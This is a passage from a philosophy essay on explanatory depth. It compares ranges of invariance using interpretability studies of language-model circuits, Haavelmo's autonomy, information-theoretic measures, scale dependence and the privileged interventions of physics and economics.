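Newton's laws include a variable for Earth's mass, which determines which law of free fall holds, and they remain correct when that mass changes. A real unifier of G1 and G2 should likewise include a variable that explains why one stops holding and the other starts. We should be able to intervene on that variable and correctly predict which generalization will then hold.

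The patch does imply that raising $x$ far enough makes G1 fail, but it fixes the switching point at one number. Suppose $x$ is the water a plant gets each week, in litres, and G1 fails above 4 because the roots run out of air. An account that includes the air in the soil could predict that drilling holes in the pot will raise the switching point, perhaps to 6. The patch would be wrong about the drilled pot. Planck's formula does predict how the switching point moves, because it implies that at twice the frequency, Wien's formula keeps working up to twice the temperature.

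This follows from containment, not from an extra rule we added to get rid of patches. The unifier holds wherever the patch does and also when someone changes the drainage, so it has the wider range. The patch still ranks above G1 and G2, which seems acceptable because it would let someone who has only G1 answer more what-if questions.

Even if a wider account really unifies G1 and G2, we can't infer from it whether G1 is deeper than G2. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than both the Earth law and the Mars law, but that doesn't settle how those two compare with each other.

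### Combined accounts of neural networks

A circuit can have a wide range in the same trivial way as the conjoined law. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for one circuit in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, using a dataset that combined two tasks. Half the prompts were sums. The other half listed which object was in which box, and the model had to name the object in one of them. A faithfulness score of 1 meant that the circuit matched the whole model, and 0 meant that it matched a baseline with everything ablated.

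A circuit found on sums alone had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the specialised circuit for each task. But 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one specialised circuit, including 15% that appeared only in the one for sums and 55% only in the one for boxes. The mixture circuit mostly pools two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its faithfulness scores alone.

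Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built something more like the patch. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and asked what the network had worked out partway through. One possibility is that it has already added the first two numbers. To test this, they would run the network on 4 + 2 + 8 and on 3 + 9 + 7, then copy the activity that supposedly holds the first sum from the second run into the first. If the account is right, the network should now answer 11 + 8 = 19. An account's accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. (They call this faithfulness, but it differs from how well a circuit works alone.)

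In the first four of the network's 12 layers, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the complete sum. In the layers between, every account that made a real claim about the steps was only partly accurate, so they let different accounts apply to different inputs. They search for the largest group of inputs among which swaps succeed at a chosen rate under one account, assign that group to the account, and repeat this with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to a trivial account, in which the network holds the final answer. This account is always accurate because it makes no claim about the steps. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a non-trivial account.

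Requiring more accuracy reduces coverage. The second task was to find the truth value of formulas such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, no account alone covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, each account alone covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing. Whether two accounts need combining therefore depends on how much error we accept.

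These combinations still only patch the partial accounts together. Pîslar and colleagues sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, which doesn't explain why an input belongs to a particular group. They also scored each group only on swaps between its own members. If 88% coverage came from two equal groups, swaps within those groups would be only about 39% of all possible swaps between inputs.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs in a similar way but also look for the variable behind the split. In one test they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C". One part of the network seemed to hold the final answer, but only about 78% of swaps there succeeded. When they sorted the inputs, the two groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so a part that holds only C can seem to hold the answer.

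They then treated "A and B" as a variable, found another part of the network that held it almost perfectly, and made swaps there too. Repeating the procedure separated A from B. The results also indicated that the network does not use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)". "A and B" is what a real unifier should look like, because it explains why the first account worked on only some inputs, and we can set its value and check the result. But the researchers had chosen the formula themselves, which makes a missing variable much easier to recognise.

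Some language models also contain a switch of this kind. If a text says that Paris is in England, a model asked where Paris is can answer "England" from the text or "France" from its training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identifies a single direction in one layer's activity that controls which source a model uses. The researchers found the direction in a model they had trained further for this task, but it also worked in other versions from the same model family. One account could explain how the model answers from the text and another how it answers from memory. Neither account's range would contain the other's, and the activity along this direction determines which account applies.

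In other cases several mechanisms contribute at once. Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and must say who loves pie. On the prevailing account, it finds the position of the right clause and retrieves the name from there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that in lists of 20 clauses this worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. They identified two further mechanisms, a lexical one that finds the clause through the word in the question ("pie") and a reflexive one that follows a pointer to the answer itself ("Ann"). Their combined model gives the answer in each clause $i$ a score:

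$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, so nearby clauses also get some weight. The other two terms each add a weight $w$ to a single clause. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every clause as equally likely.

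This formula, unlike a patch, covers cases in which the mechanisms select different clauses. The researchers created these cases by copying activity between prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues can also partly explain why the mixture changes. These models process text from left to right, so the activity at "Ann" contains nothing about the later word "pie". The lexical mechanism therefore can't find "Ann", and the model needs the reflexive one. As this explanation predicts, removing the lexical term hardly mattered when the answer came first in its clause, but it reduced the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last.

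Other parts of the formula only record where the mixture changes. The lexical and reflexive weights are fitted separately for each clause, and the formula doesn't explain why position becomes unreliable in the middle. When the researchers added filler sentences, up to about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the lexical mechanism weakened and position mattered slightly more. The amount of filler is a background condition for this formula, as the planet's mass was for Galileo's law.

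A combination of mechanisms can also fit well without showing that the mechanisms are separate. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models choose a person's pronoun when the text also mentions someone else. They combined three mechanisms, based on the pronoun the text gave the person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the person's occupation. The combination accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, and no single mechanism was enough. But the parts of the network they matched to the given pronoun and to the stereotype behaved so similarly that they may not be distinct.

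### When a wider account is missing or too large

In principle, a wider account nearly always exists. Weslake argues that, if a reasonable form of physicalism is true, a fundamental physical explanation of an event can answer any what-if question about it. Similarly, we can use the complete set of weights in a neural network such as GPT-2 small to calculate its output for any prompt and any intervention inside the network. This calculation meets the requirement for a real unifier, because it includes whatever factor determines which of two circuits applies, and we can intervene on that factor. But nobody can understand GPT-2 small by reading its 124 million weights, so we need a wider account that is much smaller than the whole network.

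There may be no wider account. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that it is hard to write down an algorithm for everything a language model does to predict the next word, and that a search for the circuit may return the whole model. Rai and colleagues propose finding a separate circuit for each group of similar inputs, but they leave open how to assign new inputs to groups and what to do when nobody can describe what a group has in common. If no description exists, a patch may be the best we can do.

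A split can also mean that the original account was wrong. Li and colleagues tested a part of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city, and only 14.3% of swaps succeeded. Sorting the inputs produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with about 98% success. But swaps worked mainly between cities with the same language. The answer should stay the same in those cases anyway, so the high score is weak evidence that this part represents language at all.

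Finally, a wider account can be less accurate where the narrower ones worked. Hitchcock and Woodward cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that physicists never derive laws such as those for radioactive decay from fundamental laws alone, but always also rely on idealizations and approximations. If we accept only small errors, the fundamental theory may therefore fail in some cases where a law fitted to data holds, in which case its range would not contain the whole range of that law.

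## The view that ranges can be measured

If every range of invariance had a size, as every interval has a length, we could rank any two explanations by the sizes of their ranges. We could also calculate how much deeper one is than the other, which we can't do from containment alone. And we would have an answer in the hardest case for the partial order, where neither range contains the other, because a range from 0 to 7.9 is longer than one from 3 to 8.

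But length is only one measure among many, and we need a reason to prefer it.

### Haavelmo's measure of autonomy

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used the word "autonomy" for roughly what Woodward calls invariance. He imagined a class $\Omega$ of structures, meaning possible systems of economic relationships, wide enough that some member would approximately describe the economy in any situation that could realistically arise. A relation $A$ holds in some of these structures, which make up the set $W_A$. Its degree of autonomy is greater the larger $W_A$ is compared with $\Omega$. If $m$ is the measure of size, we can write this as the ratio

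$$\frac{m(W_A)}{m(\Omega)}$$

Haavelmo required only that $m$ is never negative, that $m(\Omega)$ is positive, and that $m$ is at least as large for a set as for any of its subsets. He offered "importance" and "credibility" as alternatives to "size", so he does not seem to have had a particular measure in mind.

As the containment result implies, these conditions don't settle how to rank G1 (0 to 4) and G2 (3 to 8). Suppose a measure gives weight $a$ to the values below 3, where only G1 holds, $b$ to those from 3 to 4, where both hold, and $c$ to those from 4 to 8, where only G2 holds. Then

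$$m(\text{G1}) - m(\text{G2}) = (a + b) - (b + c) = a - c$$

The overlap drops out, and the ranking depends on whether interventions below 3 count for more than interventions above 4. Haavelmo's conditions allow either.

Haavelmo may not have needed anything stronger. He mainly wanted to compare basic economic relations with relations derived by combining them. In one of his examples, demand for a good depends on its price, income and the cost of living. If these three happen to have moved together in a regular way for years, a simple equation may fit the data very well without being a demand function, and it will break down as soon as prices follow a different pattern. Haavelmo held that a combined relation is never more autonomous than the relations behind it. As long as whatever breaks one of the original relations also breaks the combination, the combination's range is nested inside the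 range of each original, and every measure that meets his conditions ranks them the same way. He had no procedure for finding highly autonomous relations and called the search an art that relies on intuition and factual knowledge.

### Why counting fails

Marcellesi (2012), in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, argues that we cannot measure the size of a range by counting the interventions in it. His example is the generalization that the position of the gear stick in a manual car determines which gear the car is in. If this generalization holds when the driver puts the stick into third with a particular hand movement, it would also hold for infinitely many very slightly different movements. He relies on David Lewis's view that the space of possibilities is dense, so that we never run out of possibilities very similar to a given one. Hitchcock and Woodward include possible interventions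 as well as actual ones, so every generalization that is invariant under one intervention is invariant under infinitely many. The number of interventions therefore cannot explain why some generalizations are deeper than others.

We could treat all these movements as the same intervention, because each puts the stick into third, and count only the resulting positions. A gearbox has about six. But this doesn't help with the water that a plant receives, since there are infinitely many amounts between 0 and 4 litres. We can pair every number from 0 to 4 with exactly one number from 3 to 8, by matching $x$ with $3 + 1.25x$, so in the mathematical sense the two ranges have equally many members. The ranges from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 4 also tie if we count their members, although the first is clearly wider because it contains the second.

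In his dissertation, *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, Marcellesi (2016) instead reads Hitchcock and Woodward as holding that a generalization's depth depends on which what-if questions it answers, not how many. He also reads their account as only comparing generalizations, so we can't call one "deep to degree $d$". On this reading, a measure would be an addition to the range account and would need its own defence.

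Lewis and Belanger also reject counting, in their case as a test of a scientific model's generality. They propose to use measures on local spaces of possibility, such as the space of possible proteins, and to equate a model's generality with the measure of the possibilities to which it applies. Their example is structural genomics, a project to build three-dimensional models of proteins and other large biological molecules. In homology modelling, biologists use one protein's known structure as a template for related proteins whose structures they don't know. Lewis and Belanger describe the resulting models as applying widely but imperfectly to the space of possible proteins.

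A local space makes the task more manageable because we don't have to compare interventions on systems as different as proteins and planets. But we still have to choose a measure on it, and the choice can change which model has the larger range. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A chain of 100 has 1,900 variants that differ from it in one place and about 1.8 million that differ in two. Suppose one model is correct for all the one-place variants and no others, and another is correct for 1% of the two-place variants and no others. If every variant counts equally, the second model's range is more than nine times as large. If the one-place variants as a group count as much as the two-place variants as a group, the first model covers 50% of the total and the second covers 0.5%.

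### Measures from information theory

Philosophers of biology have developed precise measures of a closely related property, the range of influence of a cause over its effect. Woodward's example is a radio. The dial can select many stations, while the on/off switch can produce only sound or silence, so the dial has the greater range of influence.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, measure this using entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. If an effect $E$ has possible values $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ with probabilities $p(e_1), p(e_2), \ldots$, its entropy in bits is

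$$H(E) = -\sum_j p(e_j)\log_2 p(e_j)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Now suppose that someone intervenes to set the cause $C$ and we learn which value they chose. The average uncertainty about $E$ that remains is $H(E \mid \hat{C})$, where the hat indicates that the value comes from an intervention. The causal mutual information is the amount by which our uncertainty has fallen:

$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

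The hat means that the barometer's reading is set by intervention, so the causal mutual information between the reading and storms is zero, even though observing the reading helps us to predict storms.

Suppose the radio gets eight stations. If someone sets the dial to each of them equally often, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about the station before we know the setting and none after, so the causal mutual information is 3 bits. The switch provides 1 bit if it is on half the time. But if someone sets the dial to a favourite station 93% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, the dial provides only about 0.56 bits, less than the switch. Griffiths and colleagues accept that specificity depends on how often each setting is used, and state that it is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

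They applied their measure to coding DNA to assess attempts to single out genes as more specific causes than other mechanisms in the cell. One such mechanism is alternative splicing, which lets a cell make different proteins from one gene. They raised several challenges for these attempts. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber (2017) argues that these challenges can be answered.

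Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, thinks that range of influence, which this formula measures, is different from invariance. According to him, *Comparing Causes* (Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz 2017) proposed using the formula to measure invariance too. Bourrat imagines two genes that affect hair, each with six equally probable variants. Two variants of the first gene cause straight hair, two cause wavy hair and two cause curly hair, so the causal mutual information is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. With the second gene, one variant causes straight hair, two cause wavy, two cause curly and one causes kinky, which gives 1.92 bits. The second gene therefore has the greater range of influence, but Bourrat considers it less invariant because some hair types are caused by one variant and others by two.

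His measure starts with the information that a single value of the cause provides about a single value of the effect:

$$\text{pmi}(e_j;\hat{c}_i) = \log_2\frac{p(e_j \mid \hat{c}_i)}{p(e_j)}$$

The average of this quantity is the causal mutual information. Bourrat measures how much the quantity varies by taking its standard deviation across the values of the cause and across the values of the effect, then averaging the two. Each variant of the first gene provides 1.58 bits, so the gene scores 0, the most invariant score possible. For the second gene, the variants for straight and kinky hair provide 2.58 bits each and the rest provide 1.58, so the score is above 0.

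This measures how even a relationship is, not how wide a range it covers. Bourrat explains invariance with springs that obey Hooke's law, under which the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension. The relationship is more invariant for a spring that can take more force before breaking. Suppose one spring breaks at 10 newtons and another at 50. If we consider only the forces that each spring can survive, each force produces a different extension, so both springs score 0. The scores don't reflect that one range is five times as wide, because we have to fix the range before we can apply the measure.

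Bourrat also points out that his measure ignores order. Suppose there are five sizes of settlement and five levels of happiness, with each size causing a different level. All 120 ways of matching them score 0, whether happiness rises steadily with size or jumps up and down. So the measure isn't suited to numerical variables such as $x$. He gives a second version that corrects for uneven probabilities in the population, but he doesn't think either version is better in general. He also doubts that any single measure of this kind could fully capture invariance.

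### Disputes over equal probabilities

Bourrat makes every value of the cause equally probable, which he describes as one way to make sense of possible causation. This can produce differences that have nothing to do with the system, even though it may look neutral when we have no reason to favour any value.

Erik Hoel and colleagues use a measure called effective information. It is the causal mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when interventions put the system into each of its possible states equally often. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Hoel compares descriptions of one system at different scales. If a coarse description has more effective information than a detailed one, the theory counts this as causal emergence.

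In one system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, and state 4 leads back to itself. If we set each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Setting state 1, 2 or 3 leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and setting state 4 leaves none. The average over the four interventions is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

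We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. Each always leads to itself. If we set A and B equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, so the coarse description appears to give more information about what causes what.

But the interventions have changed too. In the detailed description the system started in state 4 a quarter of the time, and now it starts there half the time. If we keep the original frequencies, A gets three quarters of the interventions, and the coarse description also provides 0.81 bits. If we use state 4 half the time in both descriptions and divide the rest equally among the other three states, both provide 1 bit. The whole gain comes from switching from a uniform distribution over the four states to a uniform distribution over the two groups. In general, grouping states cannot increase mutual information if the distribution of interventions stays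 the same.

According to Yuan and colleagues, Comolatti and Hoel compared several measures of causal effect and concluded that causal emergence does not depend on which one we choose. This partly answers the objection that the result is peculiar to one formula, but it gives no reason to divide interventions equally between A and B. A better defence is that someone who can control only whether the system is in A or B has just two options. This seems fair, but it makes the size of a causal relationship depend on who is intervening.

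### How a change of scale reverses the ranking

With a continuous variable, it isn't clear what treating all values equally means. Suppose the size of a range is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention falls inside it. If $x$ runs from 0 to 10 and the distribution is uniform in $x$, G1's range has size 0.40 and G2's has size 0.50, so G2 is deeper.

We could also describe the same interventions by the square root of $x$, which runs from 0 to about 3.16. G1 holds from 0 to 2 on this scale, and G2 holds from about 1.73 to 2.83. If the distribution is uniform in the square root, the sizes are

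$$\frac{2}{3.16} \approx 0.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.83 - 1.73}{3.16} \approx 0.35$$

Now G1 is deeper. Neither generalization has changed, and each still holds under exactly the same interventions as before.

| Distribution uniform in | Size for G1 | Size for G2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| $x$ | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The square root is a natural choice. Suppose somebody drops a ball onto soft clay from a height of $x$ metres, and we want to explain the depth of the dent. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's landing speed is proportional to the square root of the height, and from 10 metres it is about 14 metres per second. An experimenter who spread her drops evenly over heights would find that G2 holds more often, while one who spread them evenly over landing speeds would find that G1 does.

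A change of scale can't reverse the ranking of a nested pair, because it never moves an intervention into or out of a range. But it can change the relative sizes of the two ranges. A generalization that holds only from 1 to 4 has a range three quarters as large as G1's if the distribution is uniform in $x$, and half as large if it is uniform in the square root. So even when containment settles which explanation is deeper, we have to choose a scale before we can say how much deeper it is.

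Information theory doesn't remove the problem. Mutual information stays the same if we relabel heights as speeds, as long as each drop keeps its probability. But the distribution we call uniform depends on the scale. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised this problem for probability in general in 1889.

The ranking also depends on where the scale ends. If nobody could set $x$ above 6, G1 would hold over four of the six available units and G2 over only three, so G1 would rank higher even with a distribution uniform in $x$. In Haavelmo's terms, we also have to decide which structures belong in $\Omega$.

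### Attempts to justify one measure

Measures of range are easy to define, and we already have several that disagree. The difficulty is justifying one. Weslake credits a referee with making the same point about abstraction.

Perhaps some variables are more natural than others, and we should use a distribution that is uniform in those. This would rule out strange scales such as $x^{17}$, but it wouldn't decide between height and speed. The ball's kinetic energy when it lands is proportional to the height of the drop, while its momentum is proportional to its speed, and physicists have equally good uses for both. We could instead use whatever scale turns the generalization into a straight line. But if G1 is a straight line in speed and G2 is a straight line in height, we would be measuring each on the scale where it has the larger range.

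Symmetries look more promising, because they don't depend on anybody's preferences. Woodward notes that physicists expect fundamental laws to hold under shifts in place or time, under rotations, and in any inertial frame (roughly, at any constant velocity). They base these expectations on what they have found about the world. If a system's location in space makes no difference, it seems reasonable to give equal volumes of space equal weight.

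However, moving a whole system of masses doesn't alter the masses or the distances between them, so Woodward classifies it as a change in background conditions. Such a symmetry means that certain changes make no difference to the outcome, whereas dropping the ball from one metre higher does alter the dent. Symmetries could therefore help us measure stability under some background changes, but we can't use them to decide how to weigh low drops against high ones.

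We might instead require that equal ratios count equally, so that going from 1 to 2 metres counts as much as going from 4 to 8. This has some appeal for quantities such as height that have a true zero. By this measure, any range that goes down to zero is infinitely large, so G1 has the larger range. If we require that equal differences count equally, the measure is length, and G2 has the larger range. Both requirements sound reasonable, and I can't see anything about the ball or the clay that favours one over the other.

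Another approach is to list what a good measure should do and prove that only one formula does it. Kinney (2023), in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, does this for a related question, how powerfully a cause $c$ explains an event $e$. His two main requirements are that, other things being equal, an explanation is more powerful if intervening to bring about the cause makes the event more probable, and if the cause lies further back in the event's history. Together with some formal conditions, these imply that the measure has the form

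$$\frac{p(e \mid do(c)) - p(e)}{p(e \mid do(c)) + p(e) + \alpha\pi}$$

Here $do(c)$ means that an intervention brings about $c$, and $\pi$ measures how close the cause is to the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. The requirements allow any positive $\alpha$.

Kinney borrows an example from Eva and Stern in which a girl called Ettie asks her father why their football team lost. He jokes that they were losing by fifty points at the start of the fourth quarter, then adds that their best player was injured in the opening minutes. Suppose the probability of losing was 0.5 overall, 0.95 given the score and 0.8 given the injury. If the injury led to the score and the score led to the loss, $\pi$ is 0.5 for the score and 0 for the injury. The formula then ranks the score higher if $\alpha$ is less than 1 and the injury higher if $\alpha$ is more than 1. So the proof narrows the choice to a family of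 measures, but those measures can still rank the same explanations differently. The proof also takes the probabilities as given, and the dispute over G1 and G2 is about those probabilities.

In practice, experimenters run a finite number of tests, so they can count the successes. If they test every whole number from 0 to 10, G1 passes five tests and G2 passes six. If they instead choose values whose square roots are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3, G1 again passes five but G2 passes only two. Any finite list of tests gives a definite score, but that score depends on how the choice of tests weights different parts of the range.

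We could avoid choosing by weighting interventions according to how often they actually occur. But this would measure something much closer to what Haavelmo called persistence, which is how constant a relation has been under the changes that actually happened, than to autonomy, which concerns hypothetical changes. If people only drove the car in the conditions of the speed tests, the pedal relation would get the same score as the laws of thermodynamics.

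## The view that some interventions matter more than others

Woodward grants that the proper-subset test gives only a partial order, and he offers a second basis for comparing ranges. Each science treats certain changes as privileged. Its researchers especially want generalizations that hold under these changes, and they regard such generalizations as more fundamental. The privileged changes differ between physics and microeconomics, for example, because they depend on what each science has already found out about which relationships hold under which changes.

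If some interventions matter more than others, we may be able to rank two overlapping ranges without measuring them, by asking which one includes the interventions that matter more.

### Privileged changes in physics and economics

In physics, the changes that matter most are the symmetries, such as shifts in place and rotations. Woodward thinks physicists are unlikely to accept a generalization that fails under these changes as a fundamental law, whatever its other merits. Physicists might have come to expect something else of laws. On a common reading, Aristotle believed that all falling objects move toward one particular place, the centre of the Earth. Woodward thinks this was a factual mistake, and that a law could in principle have mentioned a particular place.

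Many generalizations in economics assume that people maximize their expected utility and pursue their own material interests. Drugs or brain surgery can make these assumptions false, for example by making a selfish person generous, or by making someone prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Economists have generally not been interested in these failures, at least when they are rare in the populations they study. They care much more about whether a generalization holds when people get new information or face different prices and incentives.

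Woodward's main example is the Phillips curve, which shows that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high in many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. According to some Keynesian models, this relationship would hold under at least some government interventions on inflation, so a government could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it would not hold, because higher inflation creates jobs only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of what they sell, and they will not keep making that mistake.

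A simple equation with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $u$ be unemployment, $\pi$ inflation and $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expect, all in per cent:

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

As long as people expect 2% inflation, this is the same as $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, which looks like a stable trade-off. If the government then raises inflation from 2% to 6%, unemployment falls from 5% to 3%. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, while the equation still gives 3%. The trade-off fails because people learned to expect higher inflation, which they were almost certain to do once the government began to act on the curve. For this reason, many economists would not accept the Phillips curve as a fundamental relationship, even though it might hold under many other changes.

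### Which pairs this ranks

The equation with expectations holds when expectations change, and the simple trade-off doesn't. If it also held everywhere the simple trade-off does, its range would contain the other's, and we could rank the two without privileged changes. But if a drug made everybody permanently mistake general price rises for rises in their own prices, unemployment would stay at 3% for as long as inflation stayed at 6%. The simple trade-off would then hold and the equation with expectations would fail, so neither range contains the other. Economists would presumably still think the equation with expectations is deeper, and Woodward's view can explain this because economics privileges changes in information but not mass drugging.

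Let $P$ be the set of privileged changes, and let $A$ and $B$ be two ranges. $A$ ranks above $B$ if $A \cap P$ properly contains $B \cap P$. If $A \cap P$ and $B \cap P$ are identical, we compare the whole ranges by containment. This rule never reverses a ranking that containment already gives, and it also ranks some pairs that containment leaves unranked.

This view does not always rank G1, which holds from 0 to 4, against G2, which holds from 3 to 8. If only the values from 2 to 4 are privileged, G1 ranks higher because it covers all of them. If the values from 2 to 6 are privileged, each generalization covers some that the other misses, so the view gives no ranking. It can rank two generalizations only when all the values covered by just one of them lie outside the privileged set.

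Woodward's own cases also leave some comparisons of depth unsettled. Suppose one account of saving holds when people get new information but not when interest rates change, and the reverse is true of another. Both changes are privileged in economics, and Woodward doesn't rank them. His privileged changes are also broad kinds, so we can't use them to weigh small price changes against large ones. And because the list of privileged changes differs between sciences, it can't settle a dispute between a pharmacologist and an economist who both want to explain why people gamble.

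### What a field's record can justify

A field's record gives us some reason to take seriously its view of which changes matter more. If every well-established law in physics still holds when we move the apparatus, a proposed law that fails when we move it probably omits something about the location, and we have good reason to expect that a better law exists.

But this is a reason to look for a better law, not obviously a reason to count one kind of change more than another. We could even argue the opposite, that surviving a change that breaks most generalizations should count for more. The record also depends on what researchers chose to test. Woodward notes that many microeconomists expect the relationships that survive changes in information and prices to describe individuals, not totals such as inflation. He adds that this expectation might be part of what defines their approach, in which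 case someone who rejects the approach could reject the expectation too.

The economic examples also include reasons that don't come from the record. Economists ignore brain surgery partly because it is rare. They care about information partly because governments have a purpose for the Phillips curve, which is to control unemployment, and using it that way changes what people know.

### Importance that depends on a purpose

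Kinney, who proposed the measure of how powerfully a cause explains an event, has also developed the idea that how good an explanation is depends on what its user has to decide. In *Getting the Details Just Right* (2018), he imagines a life-insurance agent, Smith, who is deciding whether to sell a policy to Jones. We could explain Jones's lung cancer by citing that he smokes or by citing the number of cigarettes he has smoked. The first explanation is better if Smith never insures smokers, because the number wouldn't affect her decision, but the second is better if she would insure some light smokers, because then it could.

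Kinney's *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations* (2019) turns this into a measure of depth for a given outcome, person and decision. It relies on decision theory, where the value of an answer is how much better we can expect to do by hearing it before we choose:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a]$$

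Here $a$ is an action and $u$ is its payoff. Suppose Smith gains 10 from a customer who stays healthy and loses 90 on one who gets cancer. Half of smokers are light smokers with a 5% risk and half are heavy smokers with a 25% risk. If she knows only that Jones smokes, his risk is 15% and she expects to lose 5 by selling, so she refuses. If she learns that he is a light smoker, she expects to gain 5 and sells. There is a 50% chance that he is one, so the answer is worth 2.5 to her. If she loses 300 on a cancer case instead, she refuses light smokers too and the answer is worth nothing.

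We can weigh what-if questions in the same way. A gardener choosing between one and two litres of water can use G1, and one choosing between five and seven can use G2. They will rank the two generalizations in opposite orders without disagreeing, because each can accept that the other's ranking is right for the other's plants. One generalization is then deeper than another only for a particular person. To get a single ranking, we would have to decide how much each gardener's choices count, which is another weighting.

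Kinney's standard can also conflict with containment. A chemist who works only with thin gases will never make a different decision because of the van der Waals corrections. Kinney holds that the right explanation for someone contains none of the information they consider worthless, so for her the ideal gas law is better than the van der Waals equation, not merely tied with it. This seems a good account of which equation she should use, but it is less plausible as an account of which is deeper, since she could agree that the van der Waals equation explains more about gases.

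The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall describes a standard of detail that doesn't depend on anyone's interests as a "holy grail", and Kinney doubts that it is worth looking for. But he aims only to explain why we sometimes prefer less detailed explanations, and he leaves room for research that has no practical purpose. A standard that doesn't depend on a decision would be most useful for such research.

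Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, also ask which what-if questions matter most, and they look for the answer in the listener's situation. If Alice says that she is tanned because she was in Rome, this explains little to a friend who knows that it rained there all week. Harding and colleagues read Woodward as using context only to settle which question is being asked, after which the quality of an answer does not depend on the listener. Marcellesi, however, reads Woodward's 2003 book as allowing the explanatory context to determine which interventions are important. On that reading, which changes are privileged could depend on purposes as well as on a field's discoveries.

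### Breadth and guidance

Our purposes also affect what kind of stability we want. In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) distinguish two ways a generalization can be more stable under changes in background conditions. A generalization has more breadth than another if it holds in every background condition where the other does and in some further ones. It has more guidance if it states a condition that the other needs but leaves out.

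Suppose a certain gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can find and afford a bungee jump. "The gene causes risk-taking" also holds where people drive recklessly instead, so it has more breadth. (Strictly, the two claims explain different outcomes, as the paper acknowledges.) "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" apply to exactly the same cases, because only the low-density kind is harmful. But the second gives more guidance, because it makes clear which cases those are.

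Breadth and guidance can conflict. Suppose a treatment usually cures patients with variant A of a gene, but cures some patients with variant B and makes others worse, and nobody can tell in advance which. "The treatment causes recovery" has more breadth because it also covers the patients with variant B who recover. "Among patients with variant A, the treatment causes recovery" provides more guidance. Blanchard and colleagues think that which explanation is better depends on whether we care more about helping as many patients as possible or about avoiding harm.

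They use guidance to explain part of the value of mechanisms. One neuron signals to another by releasing chemicals that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the other side. Knowing this doesn't give us a much broader generalization, since the later steps almost never happen without the earlier ones. But it lets us predict that the signal will fail if a drug already occupies the receptors.

Guidance doesn't help much with G1 and G2. Adding "only when $x$ is between 0 and 4" to G1 usefully tells us when to trust it, but doesn't widen its range. Blanchard and colleagues note that we may be unable to compare partly overlapping ranges if we can't measure the number and importance of the circumstances, and they set these cases aside.

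### Experiments on how people rate stable causes

*Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) reports three experiments with online participants that tested whether people prefer causal claims that hold in more circumstances.

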